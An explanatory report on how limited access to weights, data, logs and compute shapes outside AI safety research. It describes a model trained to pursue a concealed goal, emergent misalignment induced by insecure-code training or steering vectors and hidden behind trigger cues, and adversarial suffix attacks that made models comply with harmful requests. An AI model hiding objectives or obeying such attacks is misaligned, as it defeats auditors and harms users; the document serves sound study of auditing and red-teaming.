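Casper and colleagues give an example about sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor wants to know whether a chatbot answers differently when the user mentions being conservative or liberal. She could write 1,000 pairs of conversations that differ only in that detail, run them through the model, and record the activations at one layer just before the reply. Each recording is a list of numbers, h. She then trains a simple classifier on most of the recordings:

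P(conservative) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Training adjusts the list of numbers w and the number b until the classifier predicts the user's politics as well as it can. She then tests it on conversations it hasn't seen, ideally about different topics, so that it can't succeed by recognising particular words.

Casper and colleagues argue that if no classifier could tell from a model's internal activations which political views a user had expressed, this would be stronger evidence against political sycophancy than any number of even-handed replies. Their logic is right, but a capable model will almost certainly keep track of what the user just said. An auditor's probe will therefore probably detect the user's views, but this won't show whether they affect the answer. If the probe fails, the auditor may have looked in the wrong layer or used too simple a classifier.

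Editing the activations can settle whether the information matters. She averages the activations for conservative users, subtracts the average for liberal users, and calls the difference v. While the model answers a new user, she adds a multiple of v to its activations:

h′ = h + αv

α sets the strength of the edit. If the model's advice on taxes shifts as α increases, this direction in the activations influences the advice. The researcher should repeat the test with a random direction of the same length, since any large enough disturbance will change the output. Very strong edits are also hard to interpret, because they push the model into states that no real conversation would produce.

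Researchers have used both methods to study emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Dunefsky and Cohan in which adding one such vector made a model broadly misaligned without any insecure code. They also cite Giordani and colleagues, who found that the activations behind misaligned answers lie mostly along one direction that was already present in the original model. If that is right, training on insecure code moves the model along that direction, which would explain why such narrow training has such broad effects.

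Researchers with access to a model's gradients can test whether its harmful outputs can be traced to the training examples responsible. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes one such test. The researchers compute gradients for the examples of insecure code and for the harmful answers that the misaligned model later gave, then check whether the two sets point in similar directions. Outside researchers can't attempt this on a closed model, even one that its developer will fine-tune for them.

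Despite this access, researchers still don't agree on the cause. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* says this is partly because each explanation rests on a different combination of data, models and training methods, so nobody can test one against another.

Few university departments own computers that can run the largest open-weight models. The National Deep Inference Fabric, which Northeastern University runs with money from the US National Science Foundation, keeps open-weight models loaded on shared machines that researchers can use remotely. A researcher writes a short program on her own laptop, marking the layers where she wants to read or change activations. The server runs the model with her instructions inserted and returns the values she asked for. She can train probes, patch activations and compute gradients this way without owning the hardware.

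She can't use the service on closed models such as Claude or GPT, though their developers could offer something similar. Casper and colleagues describe one proposal in which auditors would have complete access to a mock model, write and debug their tests on it, and then submit the tests for the developer to run on the real one. The main difficulty is deciding which results may leave the server. A small subset of the weights would probably be harmless to share, but some combinations of weights and activations could let an outsider reconstruct the parameters. In 2024 Casper and colleagues considered designing such a service an open research problem.

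### Training data and usage logs

Researchers can't answer some basic questions about a model even with complete access to its weights. If a model scores 90 per cent on an exam, it may be good at the subject, or the exam may have been in its training data. A researcher who has the training data can search it for each question, remove any matches from the exam, and recalculate the score. A researcher who doesn't have it can write new questions and see whether the model does worse on them. A lower score suggests that the model was trained on the original exam, but the new questions may have been harder.

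The same uncertainty affects research on how models generalise. An academic interviewed by Bucknall and Trager wanted to know how training from human feedback changes behaviour that the training didn't target. When a worrying behaviour appeared, the researcher couldn't tell whether the model had generalised badly or had copied something in the data. Bucknall and Trager also describe an author who attributed a model's odd behaviour to training from human feedback, but learned from credible sources after publication that the model had never had that training.

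Memorisation is easier to prove, at least in single cases. If a model reproduces three pages of a novel word for word, it must have learned them in training. But an outside researcher can't calculate from outputs alone how much the model has memorised, because she doesn't know what the training data contained. With a fully open model, she can draw 10,000 random passages from the training data, give the model the first 50 tokens of each, and count how often it continues with the exact text. She can also check whether the model is more likely to memorise passages that appear many times in the data. With a closed model, she has to guess which texts to try, and a text the model fails to reproduce may still have been in the data.

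Some problems are visible only in the data. Casper and colleagues point to audits of widely used public datasets that found hateful and sexual material, including material related to child abuse, which earlier users had overlooked. Outside researchers can't audit a dataset this way if a company keeps it private.

To measure harm in the real world, researchers need usage logs, the records of what people asked and what the model replied. A laboratory test might show that a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one of every 500 conversations about medication, but the number of people at risk also depends on how many such conversations take place, how closely they resemble the test, and which version of the model handled them. Only the developer, or a company that has built a service on the model, has these logs.

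To examine what companies that hold this information publish, Strauss and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six US universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing before release, and paid less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. The study found large gaps in research on health care, finance, misinformation, and features that make products persuasive or addictive. It covers only published papers, so companies may know more than it suggests. But outside researchers can't use unpublished findings, and they can't fill the gaps themselves without the logs.

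*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses a hypothetical case to show how much an investigation depends on access to records. A financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The firm can use its logs to trace what the assistant read and did, and may discover that somebody tampered with a document the assistant relied on. The model's developer can check whether the training data was at fault. A regulator with only the outputs has to experiment on the assistant from outside, and may not be testing the same system, because the developer can update the model without announcing it.

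Logs record the conversation but not what the person did afterwards. A study of harm from medical advice would also need to follow patients, with their consent, and compare them with people who got their advice elsewhere.

### Is black-box access enough for an audit?

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that being able to query a model isn't enough for a rigorous audit, mainly because queries can reveal faults but can't rule them out. They add that a developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain an answer doesn't solve the problem either, because the explanation often doesn't match how the model reached it.

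In the most direct later test, Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025), researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. This supports Casper and colleagues, but the experiment was small, and because the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, it doesn't show how much the weights contributed.

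Research on emergent misalignment supports the same conclusion. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites a study of three practical remedies, all of which reduced misalignment. But some of the remaining misalignment appeared only when the prompt contained certain cues, some of which were harmless phrases. An auditor who sent ordinary questions to such a model could easily conclude that the remedy had worked completely. Charnock and colleagues cite further experiments in which altering a model's internals exposed capabilities that prompting had missed. Casper co-wrote that review, so it shouldn't count as an independent endorsement.

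Other evidence suggests that black-box testing is better at finding faults than the title of Casper and colleagues' paper implies. Amazon's researchers, for example, got around Fable 5's safeguards with prompts alone. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that attacks written by people are among the most effective against language models. They also note that attacks developed on open-weight models often work on closed ones, so outsiders can sometimes get the benefits of white-box access without having it.

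Even with white-box access, researchers can't always explain a model's behavior. They have studied emergent misalignment for more than a year in models that anyone can download, and they still disagree about its cause. An auditor with a frontier model's weights would probably find more faults than one without them, but she couldn't certify that none remained, because a frontier model is harder to study than most of these.

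Casper and colleagues' claim therefore holds up well for audits meant to rule out a danger, and less well for audits that look for problems to fix. Readers need to know which kind of audit they are reading. A finding of no dangerous capability is much stronger evidence after a month of fine-tuning and inspection than after a few days of prompting. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

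## How does limited access change what researchers choose to study?

Academics who can't get the access a project needs often drop the project and work on something else. They rarely publish anything about abandoned projects, so the effect of limited access is hard to measure. The most direct evidence is a small set of interviews from 2023. Counts of published papers cover far more researchers but include only projects that went ahead.

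### Interviews and a paper count from 2023

Bucknall and Trager interviewed 12 AI researchers who varied in seniority, research area and employer. Seven, all mainly academics, said that access to suitable models often decided whether a project went ahead. One said their lab had "just settled on other projects to avoid the limitations". Another couldn't do a project on how models behave after fine-tuning because there was no practical way to fine-tune one. The largest open models of the time were too expensive and complicated to fine-tune.

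In seven of the interviews, researchers brought up abilities that only the largest models had. One example was variable binding, in which a user tells the model that x and y stand for certain words and then uses x and y in the rest of the conversation. GPT-4 did this easily, but outside researchers couldn't examine its internals. GPT-NeoX-20B was open to inspection but struggled with the task, and one researcher doubted that it was worth studying the mechanism in a model that couldn't do the task properly. This obstacle has probably gone, since the best open-weight models are now only months behind the closed ones. The same problem recurs with each new ability, but it should now be shorter-lived.

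Limited access made little difference to some researchers. In 2023 most interpretability work used tiny models, some with a single layer, because the methods didn't yet work on large ones. Researchers who evaluated models said they still had plenty to do with prompts and replies alone. Their obstacle was more often money. A doctoral student said that collecting enough replies for statistical significance was expensive without free credits from OpenAI.

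Twelve interviews can't show how common any of this is. The interviewers also asked at least one researcher directly whether access restricted their research, which makes a "yes" more likely. Still, several answers describe particular projects, which makes them harder to dismiss than general complaints.

The same researchers' count of 66 safety papers shows how differently company staff and academics worked.

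| Who wrote the paper | Own organisation's model | API | Open model | Several kinds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company researchers | 26 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 37 |
| Academics | 1 | 5 | 10 | 2 | 18 |
| Companies and academics together | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Independent researchers | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Company researchers used their own organisation's models in 70 per cent of their papers. Academics used open models in 56 per cent of theirs and an API in 28 per cent. The kind of access also varied by research area:

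| Research area | Papers | Own organisation's model | API | Open model | Several kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 19 | 58% | 0% | 42% | 0% |
| Evaluation | 15 | 33% | 33% | 13% | 20% |
| Interpretability | 25 | 56% | 0% | 36% | 8% |
| Robustness | 7 | 29% | 14% | 43% | 14% |

Bucknall and Trager began with 30 papers from five AI organisations, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and added 36 papers that cited them. The large number of company papers is therefore not evidence about the field as a whole, and academic work that did not cite the companies' papers is missing. The contrast between company staff and academics is more reliable, although it is based on only 18 academic papers. The sample includes only one paper by independent researchers, so we can learn almost nothing about them from it.

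The count also can't show whether academics would have preferred other models. Some may choose open models for scientific reasons. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that closed models are generally unsuitable for research that evaluates, compares or interprets models, because their developers disclose too little about them. An academic who agrees loses nothing by using an open model. Others may use a closed model because it is easy to use and sometimes free, even when an open model would suit the study better.

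Researchers do occasionally report a comparison they gave up. Bucknall and Trager cite Wei and colleagues, who were testing the effects of training a model to follow instructions. Wei and colleagues left out a comparison between OpenAI's InstructGPT and GPT-3 because they couldn't tell whether that training was the only difference between the two models.

### The gap in computing power

Downloadable weights are of little use to a group that lacks the hardware to run them. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined what hardware researchers use. Among the 34,828 papers that eight leading AI conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024, it identified 5,889 about foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include today's language models. Their share of accepted papers rose from 2 per cent in 2022 to 35 per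 cent in 2024.

Researchers used Meta's open-weight Llama models most often, followed by closed models such as OpenAI's GPT. Only about 13 per cent of the papers concerned pre-training, the long initial training that produces a model. These papers reported significantly more GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips on which most AI models run) than the rest. Most researchers in the field study or adapt models that others have trained.

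The median paper used four GPUs, while the mean was 46 because a few projects used far more. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic could also use about four GPUs at a time, and 85 per cent had no budget for cloud computing. The match suggests that many academics design their projects around the hardware they have, but it could also mean that four GPUs were enough for most of the questions they wanted to ask.

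A research group with only four GPUs can't study some questions. Nvidia's A100, the chip researchers used most often, has at most 80 gigabytes of memory, so four hold at most 320. DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the open-weight models in Schreiber and Goldstein's study of emergent misalignment, has 671 billion weights. They take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each and about 336 at half a byte, so they don't fit either way. A model with 70 billion weights fits easily, but Schreiber and Goldstein got less consistent results from smaller models. Renting machines or using a shared service would help, if the group can get either.

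According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025 (91.6 per cent), academics produced one, and the two groups built another five together. Epoch AI chooses the models for this list by hand, using criteria such as state-of-the-art results and high citation rates, so it isn't a census. The list also covers only model building, which is one kind of research. But researchers who don't build these models still depend on what the developers release. In 2025 developers offered 45 of the 95 models through an API and withheld the training code for 80, so nobody else could exactly repeat the training of those 80.

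Allen and Taufer report that the computing power used to train notable models doubles about every five months. At that rate, it grows about 28-fold in two years, so a department that replaces its four GPUs with four better ones will fall further behind.

Research spending also differs a good deal between universities. In the most recent year of a survey of US computing departments that award doctorates, research spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while spending at the 10th and 25th percentiles hardly changed. The National Science Foundation, a major funder of US research, approved 19 per cent of proposals in fiscal year 2025, down from 26 per cent. Academics often need grants to win promotion, so Allen and Taufer suspect that some study what is fundable instead of what they consider most important. Their article is an opinion piece, and they call for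 surveys and interviews to find out whether this is happening.

### Does more computing power lead to better research?

Hao and colleagues found that papers from institutions with more computing power tended to be cited more often. The link was modest when they counted GPUs and stronger when they measured how many calculations the hardware could do. More computing power probably makes some papers better, because researchers can test larger models and run more experiments.

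Reputation could produce the same pattern. Suppose a sponsor pays for a famous professor's 64 GPUs, and her paper gets 200 citations because everyone in the field reads her work. An unknown lecturer has four GPUs, and his paper gets eight citations. GPUs and citations would be strongly linked even if the two papers were equally good. Citations can also lead to computing power, since well-cited researchers more easily win the grants that pay for it. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that institutional resources, reputation and researchers' networks probably influence their results.

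They also compared accepted and rejected papers at ICLR, the only one of the eight conferences that publishes its rejections. Rejected papers used fewer GPUs on average, but the two groups were very similar overall, and a paper can evidently get into a leading conference with four GPUs.

The study found no strong relationship between computing power and whether the senior author worked at a university or a company. Universities and companies also averaged similar numbers of papers per institution, at 7.9 and 8.7. These results don't show that the two have similar resources, because the comparison covers only work submitted to conferences, and a company that trains a frontier model has commercial reasons not to describe the training in a paper. Even among the published papers, companies dominated the group with the most computing power.

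Many of the hardware figures are uncertain, because only about 17 per cent of papers said how many GPUs the authors had used. Hao and colleagues therefore surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers. For 140 of these papers, they had GPU counts from both the paper and the author. In 46 per cent of those cases, the author had used more GPUs than the paper reported, sometimes for unpublished experiments. The researchers recruited respondents through university mailing lists and social media, so most were academics.

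The survey included only completed, public papers, so it shows how researchers used the computing power they had but doesn't capture projects they abandoned for lack of it. Measuring that loss would require comparing similar groups with different access, or asking researchers about their plans before they knew what access they would have.

### Terms of service and account bans

Some researchers have enough money and technical access to study a topic but avoid it because the AI company might ban them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes how this affects red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults. The terms of service at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies prohibited customers from bypassing safeguards, which red teamers have to do to test them.

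OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney have all suspended the accounts of people doing public interest research. Midjourney, which sells an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who had found that the system had a "visual plagiarism problem". It gave no warning or justification, and the artist soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscription fees. For a researcher who depends on a model, losing access may matter more than losing the money, because a ban also stops her other projects that use the model.

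Longpre and colleagues report that many researchers wait to see what others can do without being penalized before they start their own work. Some choose milder tests, such as harmless prompt attacks instead of dangerous ones, or text instead of more disturbing images. Much of the research concentrated on Meta's Llama 2, which people could run on their own machines without risking the loss of an account. OpenAI's models were also popular because they performed well, had many users and were available through an API. Many researchers were still wary of red teaming these models, although the company often enforced its rules loosely.

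This account comes from informal discussions among the 23 authors and their colleagues. They had all chosen to do safety research despite the risk, so, as the authors acknowledge, the account leaves out the people the terms deterred most. That probably makes the problem look smaller than it is. But the authors were also campaigning for a change in company policy, and they don't estimate how many studies changed or never happened.

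Terms of use can also affect researchers who use a model as an instrument. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the November 2025 terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A psychologist who tells volunteers that the model they are chatting with is a person may violate the terms of three of these companies. A sociologist who builds a tool on Claude to label the emotions in people's posts may violate Anthropic's ban on systems that infer emotions, which has exceptions only for medical and safety reasons. OpenAI forbids customers to classify individuals by their social behaviour or personal traits, which much personality research does.

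The companies probably wrote these rules with scams and surveillance in mind, and they might never notice a small university study. But a cautious ethics committee can't rely on that when deciding whether to approve a project. Security researchers have a more definite problem. OpenAI requires its own review and approval for national security uses, and Davidson and colleagues found no direct link for requesting it. They propose a standard "Research Use" addendum that would permit genuine research under ethical oversight. Because they studied only the documents and didn't interview affected researchers, they could identify which studies the terms put in doubt but not how many researchers changed their plans.

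Nobody outside the companies knows how many researchers have lost accounts. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. Users filed 398,000 appeals, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, or about one for every nine appeals. These figures cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, and don't count researchers separately.

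A case from September 2026 shows why companies find it hard to make exceptions for research. Anthropic blocked several users whose work involved bird flu, orthopoxviruses and venoms. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* notes that the company didn't know whether the users were trying to develop a deadly pathogen. Anthropic had good reason to be suspicious, because they had got around its geographic restrictions and hidden the purpose of their work. However, a legitimate virologist in a country where Claude is unavailable might do some of the same things.

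### Safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises to people who study their models in good faith. The first is a legal safe harbour, under which the company would not sue them. Without it, a company could try to sue in the United States under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under a section of copyright law that forbids bypassing technical protections. The second is a technical safe harbour, under which the company would try not to penalise their accounts and would reinstate any it suspended by mistake.

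In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, respect other people's privacy and keep sensitive details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith. A university or non-profit could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse, or an independent reviewer could hear appeals after a suspension. None of this would protect researchers from criminal prosecution, which only governments can rule out.

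An attacker could pretend to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection would depend on what people did, so anyone who broke the law or the disclosure rules would lose it. This works well for lawsuits, because a court can review the evidence afterward, but less well for safeguards that operate during a conversation, since an attacker who has already received dangerous instructions won't mind losing the account. For the most dangerous topics, companies would probably need to approve researchers in advance.

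Companies have adopted parts of the proposal. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft, though the scope remained somewhat unclear. Almost a year later, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside testing.

In January 2026, the security company HackerOne launched its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, which any organisation can adopt (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It binds only organisations that adopt it, which promise to exempt good-faith research from conflicting terms of service and not to take legal action, even when researchers bypass technical protections. The statement covers only research that is reported to the organisation, and it contains no explicit promise to keep researchers' accounts open. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls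 out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* describes OpenAI and Anthropic as generally keeping tighter control of outside testing. Neither company responded to CyberScoop's request for comment.

OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes for people who find faults. In March OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty for safety problems, such as hidden text that hijacks an AI agent in at least half of attempts. It doesn't cover jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, but researchers can apply to occasional private campaigns on subjects such as biological risk. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* covers model behaviour, but participants have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, which is awkward for academics because they need to publish.

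Bounties also influence what researchers study, because the company decides which flaws it will pay for. A sociologist might want to know whether ChatGPT gives worse career advice to people with foreign names. OpenAI says it may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a specific remedy, but a small average difference across thousands of conversations would be hard to fit into that rule.

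### Can constraint be useful?

Some limits may push academics towards good work that companies neglect. Allen and Taufer say that academics have often responded to scarce resources with creative ideas that others later used at scale. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an efficient model from the research institute AI2. It has nearly 90 times fewer weights than xAI's Grok 4 but gets comparable results on several benchmarks because AI2 carefully selected and cleaned its training data. However, AI2 had enough computing power to train a model with 32 billion weights, which a group with four GPUs would not, so its success is weak evidence about the benefits of having almost no computing power.

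*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) argues that universities can't compete with companies at the frontier and shouldn't try. It proposes that universities instead judge the quality of research, check where knowledge comes from and whether others can reproduce it, and act as a counterweight to private interests. This is a sensible division of labour, since companies have little incentive to publicise their own faults. For this role, universities need access to frontier models more than they need to build them, because they can't check a company's model without access to it. But the paper warns that proprietary models are becoming harder for universities to question or reproduce.

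Limited access doesn't always steer researchers toward neglected topics. Outsiders lack the usage logs they would need to fill many of the gaps that Strauss and colleagues found. A researcher with too few GPUs may find a way to answer her question with less computation, but one who fears a ban on her account may pick a less important question.

Nobody has compared the projects academics dropped with the ones they took up instead, so the idea that the replacements were more useful is mostly a guess. The academic who told Bucknall and Trager about settling for other projects gave avoiding the limitations as the only reason.

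## Do outside findings hold for the newest models, and can they be repeated?

An academic who settles for an open-weight model or last year's closed one usually wants to learn something about language models in general. Readers in December 2026 want to know whether the result also applies to Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. If they try to repeat the experiment, they may find that the developer has changed or withdrawn the model. Solving one of these problems can make the other worse, because the models that are easiest to preserve are rarely the strongest.

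### How far behind are open-weight models?

Raschka measures how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The calculation takes an open-weight model's score on an index that puts models from different years on one scale, then finds the first day the public could use a closed model that scored at least as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. No better open-weight model appeared in the next 29 days, so by 3 December the lag was 93 days. The lag grows daily until someone releases a better open-weight model, then drops.

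Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 175 days behind closed models when it was released. Among earlier releases, Llama 3.1 405B started 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Kimi K3 95, with little trend in either direction. Raschka counts from the day a closed model became public, and notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Open-weight models are therefore probably further behind what a developer's own staff can use.

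The gap between open-weight and closed models also depends on the skill. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared models on cybersecurity tests for Epoch AI and found that the leading open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models had half a year earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) repeated the estimate in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October, before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the gap may have narrowed since.

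Even for general ability, the measured lag depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged the frontier by 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with secret ones. Public questions can end up in training data, and developers can tune their models to do well on them. If developers of open-weight models do this more than other developers, their models will look closer to the frontier than they are. Alternatively, the eight secret tests may cover skills at which those models are worse.

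| What the estimate covers | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Best American open-weight model, same day | 177 days | Raschka |
| General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Public benchmarks, earlier analysis | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
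| Private benchmarks, earlier analysis | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

None of these figures measures how similarly two models behave. A benchmark score is roughly the share of tasks a model gets right, and two models can get the same score by solving different tasks. If each solves 60 tasks out of 100, they may have as few as 20 in common. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon the same score, 53, in October. Three companies trained those models separately, and their equal scores are not evidence that they flatter users equally often.

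A lag of three months is a rough guide to how soon open-weight models will match the coding skill of today's closed models. It is of little use for studies of deception or political bias, because these traits depend heavily on the training a company adds after a model has learned to predict text, and companies do that training differently.

### When does a result carry over to other models?

Researchers can check whether a finding holds across models by running the same test on many of them. One of the best-known attempts is *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), by Zou, Wang and colleagues. They used the gradients of open-weight models, mainly Vicuna, to search for strings of odd-looking characters that would make the models comply with harmful requests. Then they added the same strings to 388 requests and sent them to closed models, whose gradients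 they couldn't see.

The attack succeeded on about 87 per cent of requests to GPT-3.5, 66 per cent to Google's PaLM 2, 47 per cent to GPT-4 and 2 per cent to Claude 2, counting a success whenever at least one of several strings worked. A researcher's conclusion about how well the attack transferred would therefore have depended on which of these models they tested.

Vicuna's makers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, and Zou and colleagues suggested this might be why the attack worked so well on OpenAI's models. If so, a shared origin matters more for transfer than a similar score does. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't isolate it, and all these models are now obsolete.

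Findings from closed models can also fail to hold for open ones. The insecure-code experiment reliably made GPT-4o misaligned, but it clearly affected only two of twelve open-weight models in both training runs. However, weaker models, including an open-weight one, could also do what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do.

These cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that results carry over to other models when they concern something most models can already do, or when the models share training data. Results seem to carry over less well when they depend on the details of one company's training. It also matters how specific the claim is. One good example is enough to show that training on flawed code can make a model misaligned, but a finding that it makes 20 per cent of answers misaligned describes one model and one set of questions, and nobody should expect the same figure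 if either changes.

A result from ten models is much more useful than a result from one, especially if the models come from different companies and differ in size. If an effect gets steadily stronger as models become more capable, there is some reason to expect it in the next model. If it appears in some models but not others, with no clear pattern, researchers can't predict where it will appear, and that is also worth publishing. Researchers can include current closed models when the test needs only prompts, but often can't when it needs gradients or fine-tuning. In those cases, they don't know whether the result holds for the models readers care about most.

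### How old are the models in published papers?

Many researchers test a model that is well behind the frontier even when they could buy a better one. In *When Technology Outruns Science*, Gabashvili (2026) examined 1,845 publications that evaluated language models. In the earlier years, most of these were about medicine. The median publication appeared 474 days after the release of the newest model it tested. By 2026, 97 per cent of the papers whose model had an identifiable successor came out after that successor.

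A paper's findings can still be correct after a newer model replaces the one it tested, but a doctor who reads the paper has probably never used the older model.

Other studies find that the age of the models tested varies widely between kinds of publication. In medicine, the most careful evidence is also the most dated. According to *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026), the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, while the median preprint (a paper posted before peer review) tested one released only three months earlier. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) found a similar pattern in a small, hand-picked collection, although three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026 were exceptions, using models that were 455 to 722 days old.

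| Publications | Median age of the newest model tested | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Journal articles, 2023–2026 | 504.5 days | Gabashvili |
| Preprints, 2023–2026 | 218 days | Gabashvili |
| Randomised medical trials | 21 months | *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* |
| Medical preprints | 3 months | *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* |
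| 40 hand-picked records | 281 days | *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* |

Peer review causes less than half of the delay between a model's release and the publication of research on it. Gabashvili could separate the time before submission from the time after it for 545 journal articles. The median model was 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript, and the journal took another 137 days to publish. Among the articles published after a successor to the model had been released, four-fifths were also submitted after that release.

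Nobody knows how much of the earlier delay comes from limited access. Some of it is the ordinary time research takes, and some manuscripts had probably been rejected elsewhere first. Gabashvili found no clear difference in the age of the models at submission between automated studies and those with human assessors, which might be expected to take longer. The comparison is weak because the type of assessor was unknown for most of the papers.

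The delay can also be measured by model ability. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the best model in each of 12,668 papers with the best model publicly available when the researchers ran their tests. It measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The median gap was 10.45 points, almost a full model generation, and it grew by about four points a year. For comparison, Epoch AI puts the average gap between open-weight and closed models in 2026 at 8 points, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

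The 10.45 figure needs some caution because fewer than one in five of the papers with readable full text gave the date of their tests. Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. For the 746 usable papers that did give a date, the median gap was only 3.5 points. The typical paper is behind the frontier under every assumption they tried, but the size of the gap varies a lot.

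GPT-4o was still the most common main model in papers from the first quarter of 2026, almost two years after its release, even though OpenAI was selling much stronger models by then. About 5 per cent of the 2026 papers relied on GPT-3.5 or something older, though most of these said only "ChatGPT", which the audit counted as GPT-3.5. Researchers may have kept using older models partly because of price, habit and the wish to compare results with earlier papers. Gringras and Salahshoor list limited API access among the possible causes but don't estimate how much it contributed.

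Using old models does the most harm when researchers don't make clear what they tested. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of abstracts state conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models studied. Settings matter too, but only a fifth of the full texts on models that can reason step by step said whether reasoning was switched on.

The same paper illustrates how such choices add up. It starts with Claude Opus 4.6, which solved 80.8 per cent of the tasks on a coding test, and applies nine downgrades, such as using an older model and removing tools. The estimated score falls to 9.9 per cent. Six of the nine steps are extrapolated from other comparisons, so the final figure is only a rough illustration. Still, a reader who sees "AI solves a tenth of coding tasks" would badly underestimate what AI can do.

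In the main analysis, the gaps in papers with negative conclusions did not differ significantly from those in papers with positive ones. This result does not support the suspicion that sceptical researchers picked weak models, which should have made the gaps larger in the negative papers.

Models also go out of use faster than they once did. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) tracked the adoption of 62 language models in papers and, according to Gabashvili's summary, found that each later year of release was associated with a 23 per cent shorter scientific lifespan. Older models stay in use longer outside AI research. Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, found that the models scientists adopted were on average 3.3 years old in linguistics and chemistry and 6 years old in physics. But many of these are image models, and an old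 image classifier may be sufficient for an astronomer's work.

### Why the same prompt can stop giving the same result

When a researcher sends a prompt to a closed model, other software handles it before it reaches the weights. The company may first add a system prompt, which contains instructions the user normally doesn't see. Filters may then check the request, and software may send it to one of several models. The company can change any of these without changing the name on the website. If a psychologist finds that a chatbot responds less warmly to lonely people in June than it did in March, the company may have retrained the model, or somebody may have added "keep replies short" to the system prompt.

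Results from chat apps are the hardest to repeat, because companies write the apps' system prompts to suit the product and change them often. With an API, researchers usually write their own system prompt, which removes one source of variation. But Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5 could alter a customer's prompt without notice, even through the API. Replies also vary when nothing has changed, because the model picks tokens at random. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't entirely solve this, since small rounding differences on the company's computers can change which token the model picks.

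The best-known dispute about unannounced changes to a model concerned GPT-4. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, compared the March and June 2023 versions and reported that accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent. Many users had been complaining that GPT-4 was getting worse, and the paper seemed to prove them right.

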